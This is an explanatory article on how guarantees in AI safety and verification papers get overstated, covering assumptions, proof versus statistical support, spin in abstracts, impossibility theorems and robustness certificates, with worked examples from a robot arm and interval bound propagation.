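# Overclaimed guarantees in AI safety and verification papers, and how to spot them

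## What a guarantee consists of

In artificial intelligence, a guarantee is a statement that a named system has a named property on a stated set of cases, under stated assumptions, and sometimes with a stated probability. Researchers have offered guarantees for image classifiers, robots that learn by trial and error, and advanced AI systems that do not exist yet. The idea comes from formal methods, a branch of computer science in which people specify mathematically what a program should do and then prove that it does so. Chip designers use these methods routinely. Neural networks are programs whose behaviour comes from large sets of numbers fitted to data. It is much harder to prove things about them, but researchers have published many attempts.

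An overclaim is wording stronger than a paper's own proof or evidence supports. The result itself may still be correct. For example, a paper on "provably safe" control may contain a sound theorem that covers only one kind of collision, with people who move no faster than a fixed speed. Readers can usually spot the difference without advanced mathematics if they know which parts a guarantee must have and check for each.

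### The form of a guarantee

Most guarantees in the field fit one sentence:

> Method M shows that, under assumptions A, system S has property P for every case in D, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The symbol δ (delta) stands for the chance of failure that the claim allows. When δ is zero, the clause about probability is unnecessary. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes an older scheme with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check. A verification tool takes all three and outputs yes or no, usually with a counterexample for a no. The sentence above splits that environment into A and D. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that engineers write out the environment to make their assumptions explicit. The formal statement of P is the specification.

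Take an invented claim: "our robot controller is provably safe." Filled in, it might read like this.

| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| A, assumptions | No part of anyone's body moves faster than 2 m/s; cameras locate people to within 3 cm; the arm can stop within 0.3 s |
| D, cases | Every movement of a person that A permits, and every command the controller might issue |
| S, system | A learned controller plus a braking program that can override it |
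| P, property | The arm stands still before it touches anyone |
| 1 − δ, probability | 1 |
| M, method | Mathematical proof |

How close the arm can work to people depends on the speed assumed in A. During the 0.3 seconds of braking, a person covers 60 cm at 2 m/s and 48 cm at 1.6 m/s, so an engineer who assumes the lower speed can let the arm work 12 cm closer without changing the paper's title. If somebody trips and a hand shoots out at 3 m/s, it covers 90 cm. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies because the hand is moving faster than A assumes. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) assumes a human speed of 2 m/s for an arm controlled by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial, error and reward. A follow-up, *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*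 (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024), assumes 1.6 m/s for people approaching the robot. Both papers cite the same industrial standard for the figure.

The S slot is easy to fill with the wrong system. Thumm and Althoff's guarantee comes from a safety shield, a separate program that checks the arm's planned motion 250 times a second and brakes whenever it cannot confirm that the way is clear. They prove nothing about the neural network that chooses where the arm should go. A comparison network without the shield caused a dangerous collision in about 20% of simulated episodes.

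P can change while the word "safe" stays. In the 2022 paper, the arm must reach a full stop before any contact, but contact can still happen. In one experiment, about 10% of episodes ended with the simulated person walking into the stationary arm, and the authors count these as safe collisions. That is reasonable, though some readers would not expect it from the title. The follow-up gives a different guarantee. It lets a moving arm touch people, provided its kinetic energy stays below the pain and injury thresholds for the body part in question. Thumm and colleagues define the energy threshold as one at which injury is "unlikely", so P itself now allows a small probability of injury. They also assume that the person does not actively move into a hurtful contact. They have a good reason for the change, since an arm that halts whenever somebody comes near gets little work done, and they state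 it openly.

A small change in δ can matter over many shifts. If the arm meets P with probability 0.999 per shift, the chance of no failure over 250 independent shifts is 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 0.78. That leaves a 22% chance of at least one failure in a working year. A probability is therefore incomplete without its unit (per shift, per movement, per robot).

The distinction between A and D is partly a matter of convention. The limit on walking speed could go under either, and the choice doesn't matter as long as the limit is stated where readers will find it. Such limits are often missing from the abstract.

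### Proof, computed bound, statistical inference, test result

M matters as much as the other slots, because the same sentence can rest on very different support.

A proof covers every case in D, including the infinitely many that nobody will try. Thumm and Althoff's argument for the robot arm is by induction. The arm starts at rest. Before each short step, the shield looks for a braking manoeuvre that would follow the step and bring the arm to rest without passing through any place a person could have reached by then. If it finds one, the arm takes the step. Otherwise, the arm carries out the last manoeuvre that passed the check. The arm therefore always has a verified way to stop, however long it runs.

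A computed bound is a number that an algorithm returns for one system and one set of inputs, backed by a theorem that the true value is never worse than that number. Suppose a classifier labels an image "pedestrian" when its score is above zero. An algorithm computes 0.4 as a lower bound on the score across every version of the image in which no pixel differs by more than a small amount. The true minimum might be 0.9, but it cannot be less than 0.4, so the classifier labels all those versions "pedestrian". Researchers call such a result a certificate, and each new image needs a separate one.

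A statistical guarantee is inferred from a sample of runs. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in N runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. After 10,000 runs without a failure, an engineer can state with 99% confidence that p is below about 0.00046, because any higher rate would have made that result less than 1% likely. This is a real guarantee for conditions like those sampled. Papers often describe such guarantees in the language of proof. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) presents a tool that runs tests until there are enough to establish a probabilistic property, and its abstract uses "verification", "certify" and "provable guarantees". Randomised smoothing, another statistical method, adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says this shows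 that a network is robust with high probability, whereas older methods gave a yes or a no. *SoK* (2020), a survey of the field, compares deterministic and probabilistic certificates separately because they mean different things.

A test result records what happened on the cases somebody tried. Without an argument about how the tester sampled the runs, 10,000 runs with no failures support a claim about only those runs.

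*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, ranks methods of supporting a guarantee on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and automated searches for failing inputs are levels 4 and 5. In the paper's view, strong guarantees begin at level 8, where a tester who stops early can at least calculate how much remains uncovered. Level 9 is a bound that the true probability of failure cannot exceed, which includes proofs that the probability is zero. Level 10 adds that people can read and check the proof. The scale is useful, but it grades only the method of support, so a level 9 proof of a trivial property can be worth less to a factory than a decent test of the property that matters.

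### Sound and complete

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a specification for a given neural network, and answers true, false or unknown. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions of soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true.

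Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that always answers "true" is complete. A more realistic example is a search for counterexamples that answers "true" when it finds none. Szász and colleagues point out that this method is complete, since it can't find a counterexample where none exists. It is not sound, because the search can miss a counterexample that does exist.

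Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. For example, suppose a network's score is 1 + x − x, with x between −1 and 1. The score is always 1, but interval arithmetic, a quick way of computing bounds, treats the two appearances of x as independent and computes a lower bound of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The verifier therefore cannot confirm that the score stays above zero and returns "unknown", even though the property holds. Complete methods avoid this but take more computing time. *SoK* reports that they were the best choice on small networks but too slow on larger ones, where a middle group of methods did best and the remaining methods had bounds so loose that they certified almost nothing.

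Others can rely on a verifier's "true" only if the verifier is sound. Completeness, which may sound more impressive to a newcomer, spares the designer a needless "unknown". Even a sound verifier's "true" applies to a mathematical network, which the running program may not match.

### The words in titles

"Provable" has an exact meaning in logic: a statement is provable if it has a proof in a given formal system. In *Provably considered harmful*, a 2015 post on the blog Mathematics and Computation that he called a rant, the mathematician Andrej Bauer argued that titles such as "A Provably Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing" need only say "optimal algorithm". He considered four reasons an author might add "provably". The author might have shown that a proof exists without finding it, might be studying which formal systems can prove the algorithm optimal, or might have a proof and be keeping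 it secret, but hardly any paper fits these cases. The author might also want to distinguish proved claims from unproved ones, but Bauer thought the unproved claims should carry the label instead.

In the comments, Peter Selinger defended "provably" where being able to prove something is the goal, and in fields where testing is the accepted standard and an author wants to signal something more. Another commenter gave the example of simulated annealing, a search method that provably converges on the best solution, where the word separates a clear theoretical result from its unclear consequences in practice. Bauer conceded that people who work on algorithms need a way to write "I actually proved this", though he would rather make everyone else write "heuristically optimal".

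His case depends on algorithms being mathematical objects, for which demonstrating a property means proving it. A robot in a room with a person is not a mathematical object, so "provably" does add information to a title about the robot. But that information is only about M, and a safety claim usually fails in A, D or P. One commenter's milder rule, that an abstract should explain what "provably" in the title means, would suit AI safety well. *PROVEN* (2018) mixes the language of proof and probability. Its name abbreviates "probabilistically verify", its result concerns inputs disturbed by random noise of an assumed kind, and it describes a confidence level of 99.99% as "almost 100% guaranteed to be certified".

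"Certified" has a different meaning in regulation. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines certification as attestation by a third party, and calls a supplier's attestation of its own product a "declaration". By these definitions, researchers who compute certificates for their own network have issued declarations. The standard adds that the assurance an attestation gives is not in itself a legal guarantee.

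To call a product or claim "verified", the same document requires objective evidence that it meets stated requirements, which a good test report can supply. Specialists in formal methods usually mean a proof, though Seshia and colleagues extend "formal verification" to simulations that search for violations of a formal specification. "Guaranteed" is looser still. Shoppers take it to mean a promise backed by a refund, while *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) applies it both to systems that are certain to meet their specification and to systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability.

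In work on classifiers, "robust" normally means that the classifier gives the same label to every input within a distance ε of a given input. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which is that something copes with rough treatment of all kinds.

The word "safe" also has several meanings. In formal methods, a safety property is, roughly, one whose violation always shows up after finitely many steps ("the arm never touches a person while moving"), and it need not concern harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes in passing that it uses the broader sense common in AI. Engineering standards use a third sense. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014) defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and warns that the public takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. It advises naming the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". Under that advice,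 the title of a paper about the robot arm would promise "a controller that stops before contact", which is more informative than "a safe controller".

The best evidence of how far strong words mislead in practice comes from medicine. In *Pharmacists’ Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards*, 83% of the American pharmacists who answered the question believed, wrongly, that approval by the US drug regulator requires clinically or statistically significant results. The figure is rough, because fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, but these were professionals interpreting an official term from their own field. In *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 breast cancer patients, who took "approved" to mean anything from "safe and effective" to better than standard care.

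Two studies of AI suggest otherwise. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance. Calling the automated adviser certified or formally verified made almost no difference to how much they trusted it. The paper cites a 2024 study by Wischnewski and others that also found no effect of certification labels for AI. Perhaps the words mislead specialists more than the public. Tausch and colleagues write that a system verified as correct on all inputs is "guaranteed to work correctly in all situations during its real-world operation". Their example of a verified property is that cautious clients get low-risk portfolios, but an adviser that always meets this requirement can still lose a client's money.

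### Overclaims and other faults

Critics of a guarantee should identify the kind of fault they have found, because the remedies differ. If the induction behind the robot arm has a gap, the theorem may be false, and the authors must repair or withdraw it. If the theorem holds but the checking program contains an error, the program must be fixed and run again. Szász and colleagues mention an intermediate case, in which some verifiers that their makers describe as sound rely on solvers whose shortcuts can break soundness. Fraud requires intent, as when someone reports test runs that never took place. An overclaim can occur without any of these faults, and the remedy is to change the wording. For example, the theorem may be true, the code may work, and the authors may be honest and list every condition in the third section, but the title may still be too strong.

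A narrow guarantee can still be valuable. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to the rest of a computer) that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification. The proof gives strong protection against crashes and unsafe operations in the kernel. It does not show whether the applications running on top can be trusted, but it removes a whole class of failures from the list of things to worry about.

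Stating assumptions explicitly also lets operators monitor them. Seshia and colleagues recommend choosing assumptions that a system can check while it runs. Their example is a self-driving car that must keep a minimum distance from other objects and tracks the speed and behaviour of the vehicles around it. A factory could do the same for the robot arm, with a sensor that raises an alarm when anyone nearby moves faster than 2 m/s, so that staff know the proof no longer covers them.

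## How conditions disappear between the result and the abstract

Operators can monitor an assumption only if they know about it, and many readers never get past the abstract. Suppose engineers have proved that the robot arm stops before it touches anyone, as long as their assumptions about human speed, camera error and braking time hold. In the discussion, they write that the arm always stops in time "under the assumptions of section 3". In the introduction, it "provably stops before contact", and in the abstract, the controller is "provably safe". Each version is a fair abbreviation only for someone who has read the previous one. A reader who starts with the abstract can't tell that the proof assumes a limit on how fast people move.

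### How the wording changes

The simplest change is to drop an assumption. Authors can also keep the assumptions but extend the claim to more cases. For example, "The arm avoided contact in all 10,000 simulated episodes" becomes "the arm avoids contact". The change of tense turns a record of some episodes into a claim about all episodes, with no new evidence.

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt collected examples of such habits. They took most of them from their own papers and those of established researchers, to avoid singling out students. One example is a 2017 paper that reported "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer. The classifier made few errors on test images drawn from the same distribution as its training images, whereas dermatologists have to cope with unpredictable changes. The accuracy figures may be correct for that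 test, but "dermatologist-level" suggests that the classifier would match dermatologists in their actual work.

A technical term can also hide a condition when readers take it in its everyday sense. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that in fairness research, "opportunity" and "discrimination" have become names for simple statistics of a model's predictions, and policymakers may conclude that ethical requirements are easy to build in. "Generalisation" usually means that a model does about as well on test data as on its training data. Outside the field, it suggests that a model trained in one hospital will work in another, and a theorem about the first kind of generalisation has no bearing on the second. "Robust" and "safe" have the same problem. Once a suggestive term has a technical definition, avoiding it confuses readers as much as using it, so careful authors can't fix this alone.

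The remaining habit is to place a theorem next to an experiment that it does not explain. Lipton and Steinhardt call this "mathiness", the economist Paul Romer's word for writing that mixes words and symbols without linking them tightly. Their main example is the 2015 paper that introduced Adam, a method for adjusting a neural network's numbers during training. Adam worked very well in experiments. The paper also has a theorem that Adam converges on convex problems, where, roughly speaking, the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem did not explain the experiments. In 2018 other researchers showed that the theorem's proof was wrong, which did not affect the experimental results.

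Some sentences are neither clearly formal nor clearly informal. A 2014 paper on why networks are hard to train cites a result from statistical physics that, in high dimensions, all local minima of certain random functions are likely to have an error close to the best possible. Lipton and Steinhardt could not tell whether this was a theorem that the gap between those errors and the best possible one shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, or a numerical observation that the gap is small at typical settings. Such a theorem would become more useful as networks get bigger.

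Conditions can also be lost between one paper and the next. In 2015 the inventors of batch normalisation, a widely used training technique, attributed its success to a reduction in what they called internal covariate shift. They never stated how to measure this shift, yet another paper from the same year calls the difficulty it causes "well known". Later work suggests that the explanation is wrong. Steinhardt admits to something similar in a 2017 paper. He wrote that high-dimensional data give an attacker more room to construct attacks, but he had not run any experiment on the effect of dimension.

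### Spin in medical trials

Lipton and Steinhardt argue from examples and do not estimate how common these habits are. Medical researchers have counted them in reports of clinical trials, where one kind of overclaim is easy to identify. If a trial finds no statistically significant difference in its main outcome, its report should not conclude that the treatment worked.

*Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), by Isabelle Boutron and colleagues, is the standard study. They define spin as reporting that highlights a benefit despite a nonsignificant main result, or distracts readers from that result, whatever the motive. From 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006, they selected the 72 with a clearly identified main outcome and no significant difference in it. Two readers appraised each report and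 found spin in 29% of results sections, 43% of discussions and 50% of conclusions in the main text. In the abstracts, the figures were 38% for results sections and 58% for conclusions. Nearly a quarter of the abstracts had conclusions that discussed only the treatment's effectiveness.

So spin was more common further from the data, and more common still in the part most people read. The individual figures are rough because they come from only 72 reports (the 95% confidence interval for the 58% is 46% to 70%). They also apply only to trials that failed to show what their authors hoped, so they do not mean that most medical abstracts mislead.

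Later counts in other specialties are mostly similar. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin in 57% of 93 abstracts, and Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, found it in 53% of 66 abstracts on allergy and immunology. The rate was lower in myeloma, a blood cancer, where *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found spin in 35% of 71 trials. *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials* counts some kinds of spin separately. In 13% of its 87 trials, the abstract had a stronger conclusion than the full text. In 21%, the authors extended the conclusion to a wider population or setting, or from a stand-in measure to an outcome that patients care about.

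Much less research has examined whether spin changes what readers believe. A 2017 review, *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, found that only two of 35 reports had examined this. One was a randomised experiment, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), in which 300 clinicians each read one abstract of a cancer trial with a nonsignificant result. Half read the published version, which contained spin, and half read a version that the researchers had rewritten to remove it. On a scale from 0 to 10, readers of the version with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35) and the trial 0.59 points less rigorous.

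Spin swayed patients and their carers more. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin"* (2019), Boutron tested news stories about drug studies. Readers rated the benefit 1.7 to 2.3 points higher when a story contained spin. For stories about late-stage trials, the average ratings were 7.2 with spin and 4.9 without. This seems at odds with the experiment on automated financial advisers, in which the label "formally verified" barely affected trust. One difference is that the medical readers saw a whole story slanted towards a benefit, while the investors saw a label.

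A Japanese experiment suggests that readers can resist an overstated conclusion when the abstract also reports the main result. In *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019) chose published abstracts with overstated conclusions and added the main result where it was not properly reported. Primary care doctors then made sound judgements whether or not the conclusion was overstated.

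The same paper gives reason to doubt that experience or training makes readers much better at spotting overclaims. Tsujimoto and colleagues had 567 doctors score conclusions for validity out of 10, and checked whether they scored overstated ones below 5 and sound ones 5 or higher. Of the doctors who had led clinical research, 67% scored the overstated conclusions below 5, compared with 49% of the others. But only 50% of the researchers scored sound conclusions 5 or higher, compared with 60% of the others, so most of their apparent skill was general harshness. Having attended a workshop on evidence-based medicine made no detectable difference. Only about one in nine of the doctors invited took part, so these may have been keener readers than most.

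Listing caveats in an abstract seems to help readers less than including the missing result. In the randomised trial *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, the added section had no impact on how expert readers interpreted the findings. Their confidence was already low, so it had less room to fall. Still, the result counts against the common defence that an overstated abstract is harmless because the paper lists its limitations elsewhere.

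### Counts in machine learning and alignment research

Machine learning has no equivalent of the nonsignificant trial, so auditors must compare each claim with its own evidence. A narrower and easier check is whether the abstract draws its conclusion about the tested models or about AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) applied this check to 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, using a language model to classify their titles and abstracts. After a statistical correction, it estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models as a class (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). In the uncorrected data, the odds of such a conclusion rose by 23% with each year of publication. Only 18.4% of the papers with available full text state when the test took place.

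A conclusion that omits its conditions can be too pessimistic as easily as too optimistic. In a hypothetical example from Gringras and Salahshoor, researchers test a small, cheap model without tools or extended reasoning, and their abstract states that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A better model might also fail, but the audit was not meant to test that. It shows only that the abstract makes a claim about all language models based on evidence from one.

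James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, tried to measure overstatement directly. They collected 872 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, along with their peer reviews. Eight language models picked out 10,641 sentences in the abstracts and introductions that state the authors' own findings. The models then searched the rest of each paper for passages, tables and figures that support each claim. They scored each claim from 0 (fully supported) to 1 (clearly overstated), first from the paper alone and then with each reviewer's comments.

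To check the scores, two people with doctoral-level training rated 30 of the claims against their evidence. Agreement between the models and the people was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. James and colleagues call this substantial, but by the usual convention even tentative conclusions require at least 0.667, and 30 claims is a small sample. The scores are therefore better for comparing large groups of claims than for judging any one paper. James and colleagues want a high score to prompt a closer human review rather than a rejection.

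Seeing the reviews raised scores by only 0.028 on average, but low and high scores moved in opposite directions. Claims that had scored below 0.3 rose by about 0.10, and claims that had scored above 0.7 fell by about 0.14. James and colleagues suggest that the reviews calibrated the models. Part of the effect could also be regression to the mean, since claims selected for an extreme first score tend to get a less extreme second score when scoring is noisy.

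In a case study showing how much a few words can matter, James and colleagues wrote several versions of one claim from a paper and kept the evidence the same. The paper was about how a training method moves a language model's internal representations of text, and its evidence was measurements and plots showing that the representations drift towards a central point.

| Wording of the claim | Score |
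|---|---|
| Observations "suggest" that the drift is one of several processes at work | 0.1 |
| The representations move towards the centre, with more areas "better defined" | 0.2 |
| The movement is "consistent" and "clarifies" poorly represented regions | 0.6 |
| The authors "formally prove" that the representations converge at the centre | 0.85 |

The last version is wrong about the kind of evidence, since no proof exists. It was written by hand to be easy to catch, and subtler cases would test the method better. Across the whole dataset, claims with higher scores used more words that express completeness and certainty, such as "fully", "exactly" and "guaranteed", and slightly fewer verbs such as "show" and "demonstrate".

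None of this gives a rate of overclaiming for machine learning. James and colleagues chart the distribution of scores but don't state an average or the share of claims that were overstated. Their sample is also unusual, because they kept only papers to which every reviewer had given the same overall score, to reduce the influence of individual reviewers' tastes. Overstated papers may divide reviewers, because one is impressed by the abstract and another checks the experiments. If so, the sample has too few overclaims. It could also have too many, if bold wording impresses every reviewer.

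The evidence for alignment research is thinner still. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten papers. Four were on training models from human feedback, three on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and safety evaluation, two on the inner workings of networks and one on robustness. Navaie alone judged each paper on five yes-or-no questions. Nine papers discussed their limitations in more than a token way. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, including all the red-teaming and robustness papers. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim.

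Navaie writes that the upper end (27.8%) of the confidence interval for that last figure "is sufficient to establish that the practice cannot be common". A few paragraphs later, Navaie describes the same figures as only indicative and not claims about the whole field. The second description is right, because if a quarter of all alignment papers cited independent verification, a random sample of ten would still contain no such paper about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). A "no" is also more likely because other teams usually replicate a paper after it appears, when it is too late for the paper to cite them. A larger study is under way, with at least 30 papers and a second coder.

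Navaie rightly credits the nine discussions of limitations, while noting that the standard was low. They suggest that alignment researchers often state their conditions. If the medical experiments are a guide, stating them may not be enough when the main claim stays unchanged.

### Why authors overstate

Authors leave out some conditions for lack of space, since an abstract has room for perhaps 200 words and a full list of assumptions could take up half of them. But authors also benefit from strong wording. Early in his doctorate, Lipton showed a draft to an experienced colleague, who told him that it needed more equations. The colleague was describing how reviewers behave, not defending the practice. Lipton and Steinhardt speculate that the field's rapid growth since about 2012 has left too few experienced reviewers, and that newer ones are easier to impress with an irrelevant theorem. They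 also speculate that press coverage and investors, who sometimes fund a company on the strength of a single paper, add to the temptation to overclaim.

Limited evidence suggests that spin attracts readers. A 2025 study by Stavrova and others, cited by James and colleagues, found that publications with promotional language in the abstract receive more citations and public attention. This is only a correlation, since researchers may write more excitedly about better results. The 2014 experiment on cancer abstracts avoids this problem because it randomly assigned clinicians to read an abstract with or without spin. Those who read the version with spin were 0.77 points more interested in reading the full article, even though they thought the trial less rigorous. Authors who mainly want to be read therefore have a reason to use spin even when readers partly recognize it.

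Early readers told Lipton and Steinhardt that a faster, messier process might produce more progress overall than stricter standards would. They cited the breakthrough paper on image classification, which combined several techniques without testing which ones mattered. Some later proved unnecessary, but the experiments took so much computation that waiting to find out might not have been worthwhile. This argument is reasonable for experiments but much weaker for the conditions of a guarantee, which the authors already know and could add in a clause.

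### Impossibility theorems

Discouraging theorems lose their conditions in the same way as reassuring ones. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI (artificial general intelligence) all at once, but the result depends on how the paper defines those three terms. In its framework, a system receives a problem and either answers it or replies "don't know". The system is safe if it never gives a false answer, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

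The simplest version of the proof assumes an AI system S that always replies, and uses a short program G that asks S whether G is certain to finish running. If S answers yes, G loops forever; otherwise, G stops at once. A safe S cannot answer yes, because the answer would be false. So S gives some other reply, and G stops. Anyone who accepts that S is safe can therefore prove that G finishes, but S can never give that answer. Under the definition, one such problem is enough to show that S is not an AGI.

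The human has the advantage only because G consults S. A program that asked a particular mathematician for a prediction and then did the opposite would defeat that mathematician too. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general, and they note that S could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Retraining S to handle G does not get around the theorem, because someone can write a new G for the retrained system.

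Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version of the result for systems that give probabilities and need only be right to within 0.25. For any such system that always finishes its own computation, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99, but on which the system gives no answer.

"Safe" in Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem has almost nothing to do with harm. A system that replies "don't know" to every question counts as safe, and so does one that gives accurate instructions for making a nerve agent, but a medical adviser that makes one mistake in a billion answers does not. Panigrahy and Sharan give their definitions in the abstract and note that real systems may rely on other, more practical ones. But they open the discussion at the end by stating that "safety, trust and AGI are mutually incompatible", without adding "as we define them". A reader who quotes that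 sentence alone will pass on a claim that nobody has proved.

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, is open to a similar misreading. Take any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack. The theorem states that no single procedure can take any program whatever and always answer correctly, yes or no, whether it has the property. If "never causes harm" is such a property, it can seem to follow that nobody can ever prove an AI system harmless. The two statements differ in the order of their parts:

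- Rice's theorem: for every checking procedure, there is some program on which it fails.
- The misreading: there is some program, namely the one that matters, on which every attempt at proof fails.

A theorem that no procedure can correctly answer yes or no for every program does not imply that no particular program can be verified. Anyone can prove that a program which prints "hello" and then stops will stop, and the seL4 team proved far more about a working operating-system kernel. The theorem also doesn't apply to a verifier that may answer "unknown". Engineers can use such a verifier by rejecting every design on which it answers "unknown".

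For many questions about a single neural network, the obstacle is computing time. A classifier for greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. A computer could in principle settle any question about the labels by trying every input, but not within the lifetime of the universe. Rice's theorem rules out something else, a universal safety checker that accepts any program from any developer and always returns a correct verdict. That matters to a regulator who wants to buy such a checker, but much less to an engineer who can choose which program to build.

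Panigrahy and Sharan include the necessary qualifier when they say that fully automatic verification of arbitrary programs is impossible "in the general case". They also cite a 2021 paper that draws on the same mathematics, *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, whose title has no such qualifier.

Researchers also drop the condition from the no-free-lunch theorem, a standard result about learning and search. The theorem is roughly that no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Lipton and Steinhardt report that researchers commonly cite it to justify methods that come with no guarantee. But the problems people want to solve are a small, orderly part of all possible problems, and the theorem does not rule out guarantees for those.

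## What a robustness certificate covers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. In the best-known case, from a 2015 paper by Goodfellow and others, faint noise added to a picture of a panda changed a classifier's answer from "panda" to "gibbon", although the picture looks the same to people. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) give the usual formal definition in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example for x if the two are within a small distance ε of each other and the model labels them differently. This definition compares the model's two answers with each other, not with the correct answer.

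Early defences failed one after another, and *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) recounts part of the sequence. Training on altered images helped against attacks that search in a single step, so attackers began to use several steps. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's outputs, countered those attacks until someone bypassed it too. A robustness certificate is meant to end this cycle because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

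### The certified statement

For a classifier F, an input x and a radius ε, a certificate proves that

> F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. Most published certificates for images use either the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the input, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the ordinary straight-line distance. The norm and the radius together define the threat model, the set of changes the attacker is assumed to be able to make.

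A typical ℓ∞ radius is 2/255. Image files usually store each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and researchers divide these by 255. A radius of 2/255 therefore lets each stored number change by up to two, so a red value of 100 can become anything from 98 to 102. All the numbers can change at once, in different directions. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of these numbers, so there are up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, altered versions, counting only whole-number changes. A certificate at this radius covers all of them, but it doesn't cover a picture in which even one number has changed by three.

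### Interval bound propagation by hand

The simplest way to compute a certificate is interval bound propagation. It replaces each number in the network with a range and works out, layer by layer, how far the range can spread.

Suppose a small network has one input x and two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x + 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The margin is the predicted class's score minus the rival class's score, which here is h₁ − h₂ + 0.1. The label stays the same as long as the margin is above zero. The input is x = 0.

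| Quantity | Radius 0.04 | Radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | [−0.04, 0.04] | [−0.1, 0.1] |
| x + 1 | [0.96, 1.04] | [0.9, 1.1] |
| h₁, and also h₂ | [0.96, 1.04] | [0.9, 1.1] |
| h₁ − h₂ | [−0.08, 0.08] | [−0.2, 0.2] |
| margin | [0.02, 0.18] | [−0.1, 0.3] |

At radius 0.04 the margin cannot fall below 0.02, so the input gets a certificate. At radius 0.1 the lower bound is negative, so it does not. But h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so the true margin is 0.1 for every x and the network never changes its label. The method does not capture this because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, as in the earlier example of 1 + x − x.

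A complete verifier gets round the problem by splitting the input range into pieces and bounding the margin on each, a method called branch and bound. In this example, the lower bound on the margin over any interval of x is 0.1 minus the interval's length. Splitting [−0.1, 0.1] into two halves of length 0.1 gives a bound of zero on each, which is too weak to prove the property. Splitting it into three equal pieces of length 0.067 gives a bound of 0.033 on each, which proves the property for the whole radius. On large networks, the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

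Real networks need only one more rule, which *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) gives for layers that compute weighted sums. The midpoints of the ranges pass through the layer like ordinary inputs. The half-width of each output range is the sum of the input half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Half-widths never cancel, so the ranges in a deep network soon become too wide to be useful.

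Researchers therefore train networks to keep the ranges narrow. Certified training penalises a network for a poor worst-case bound as well as for wrong answers. The resulting networks are easier to verify but less accurate on unaltered images, so the designer has to balance ease of verification against accuracy.

### Certified accuracy

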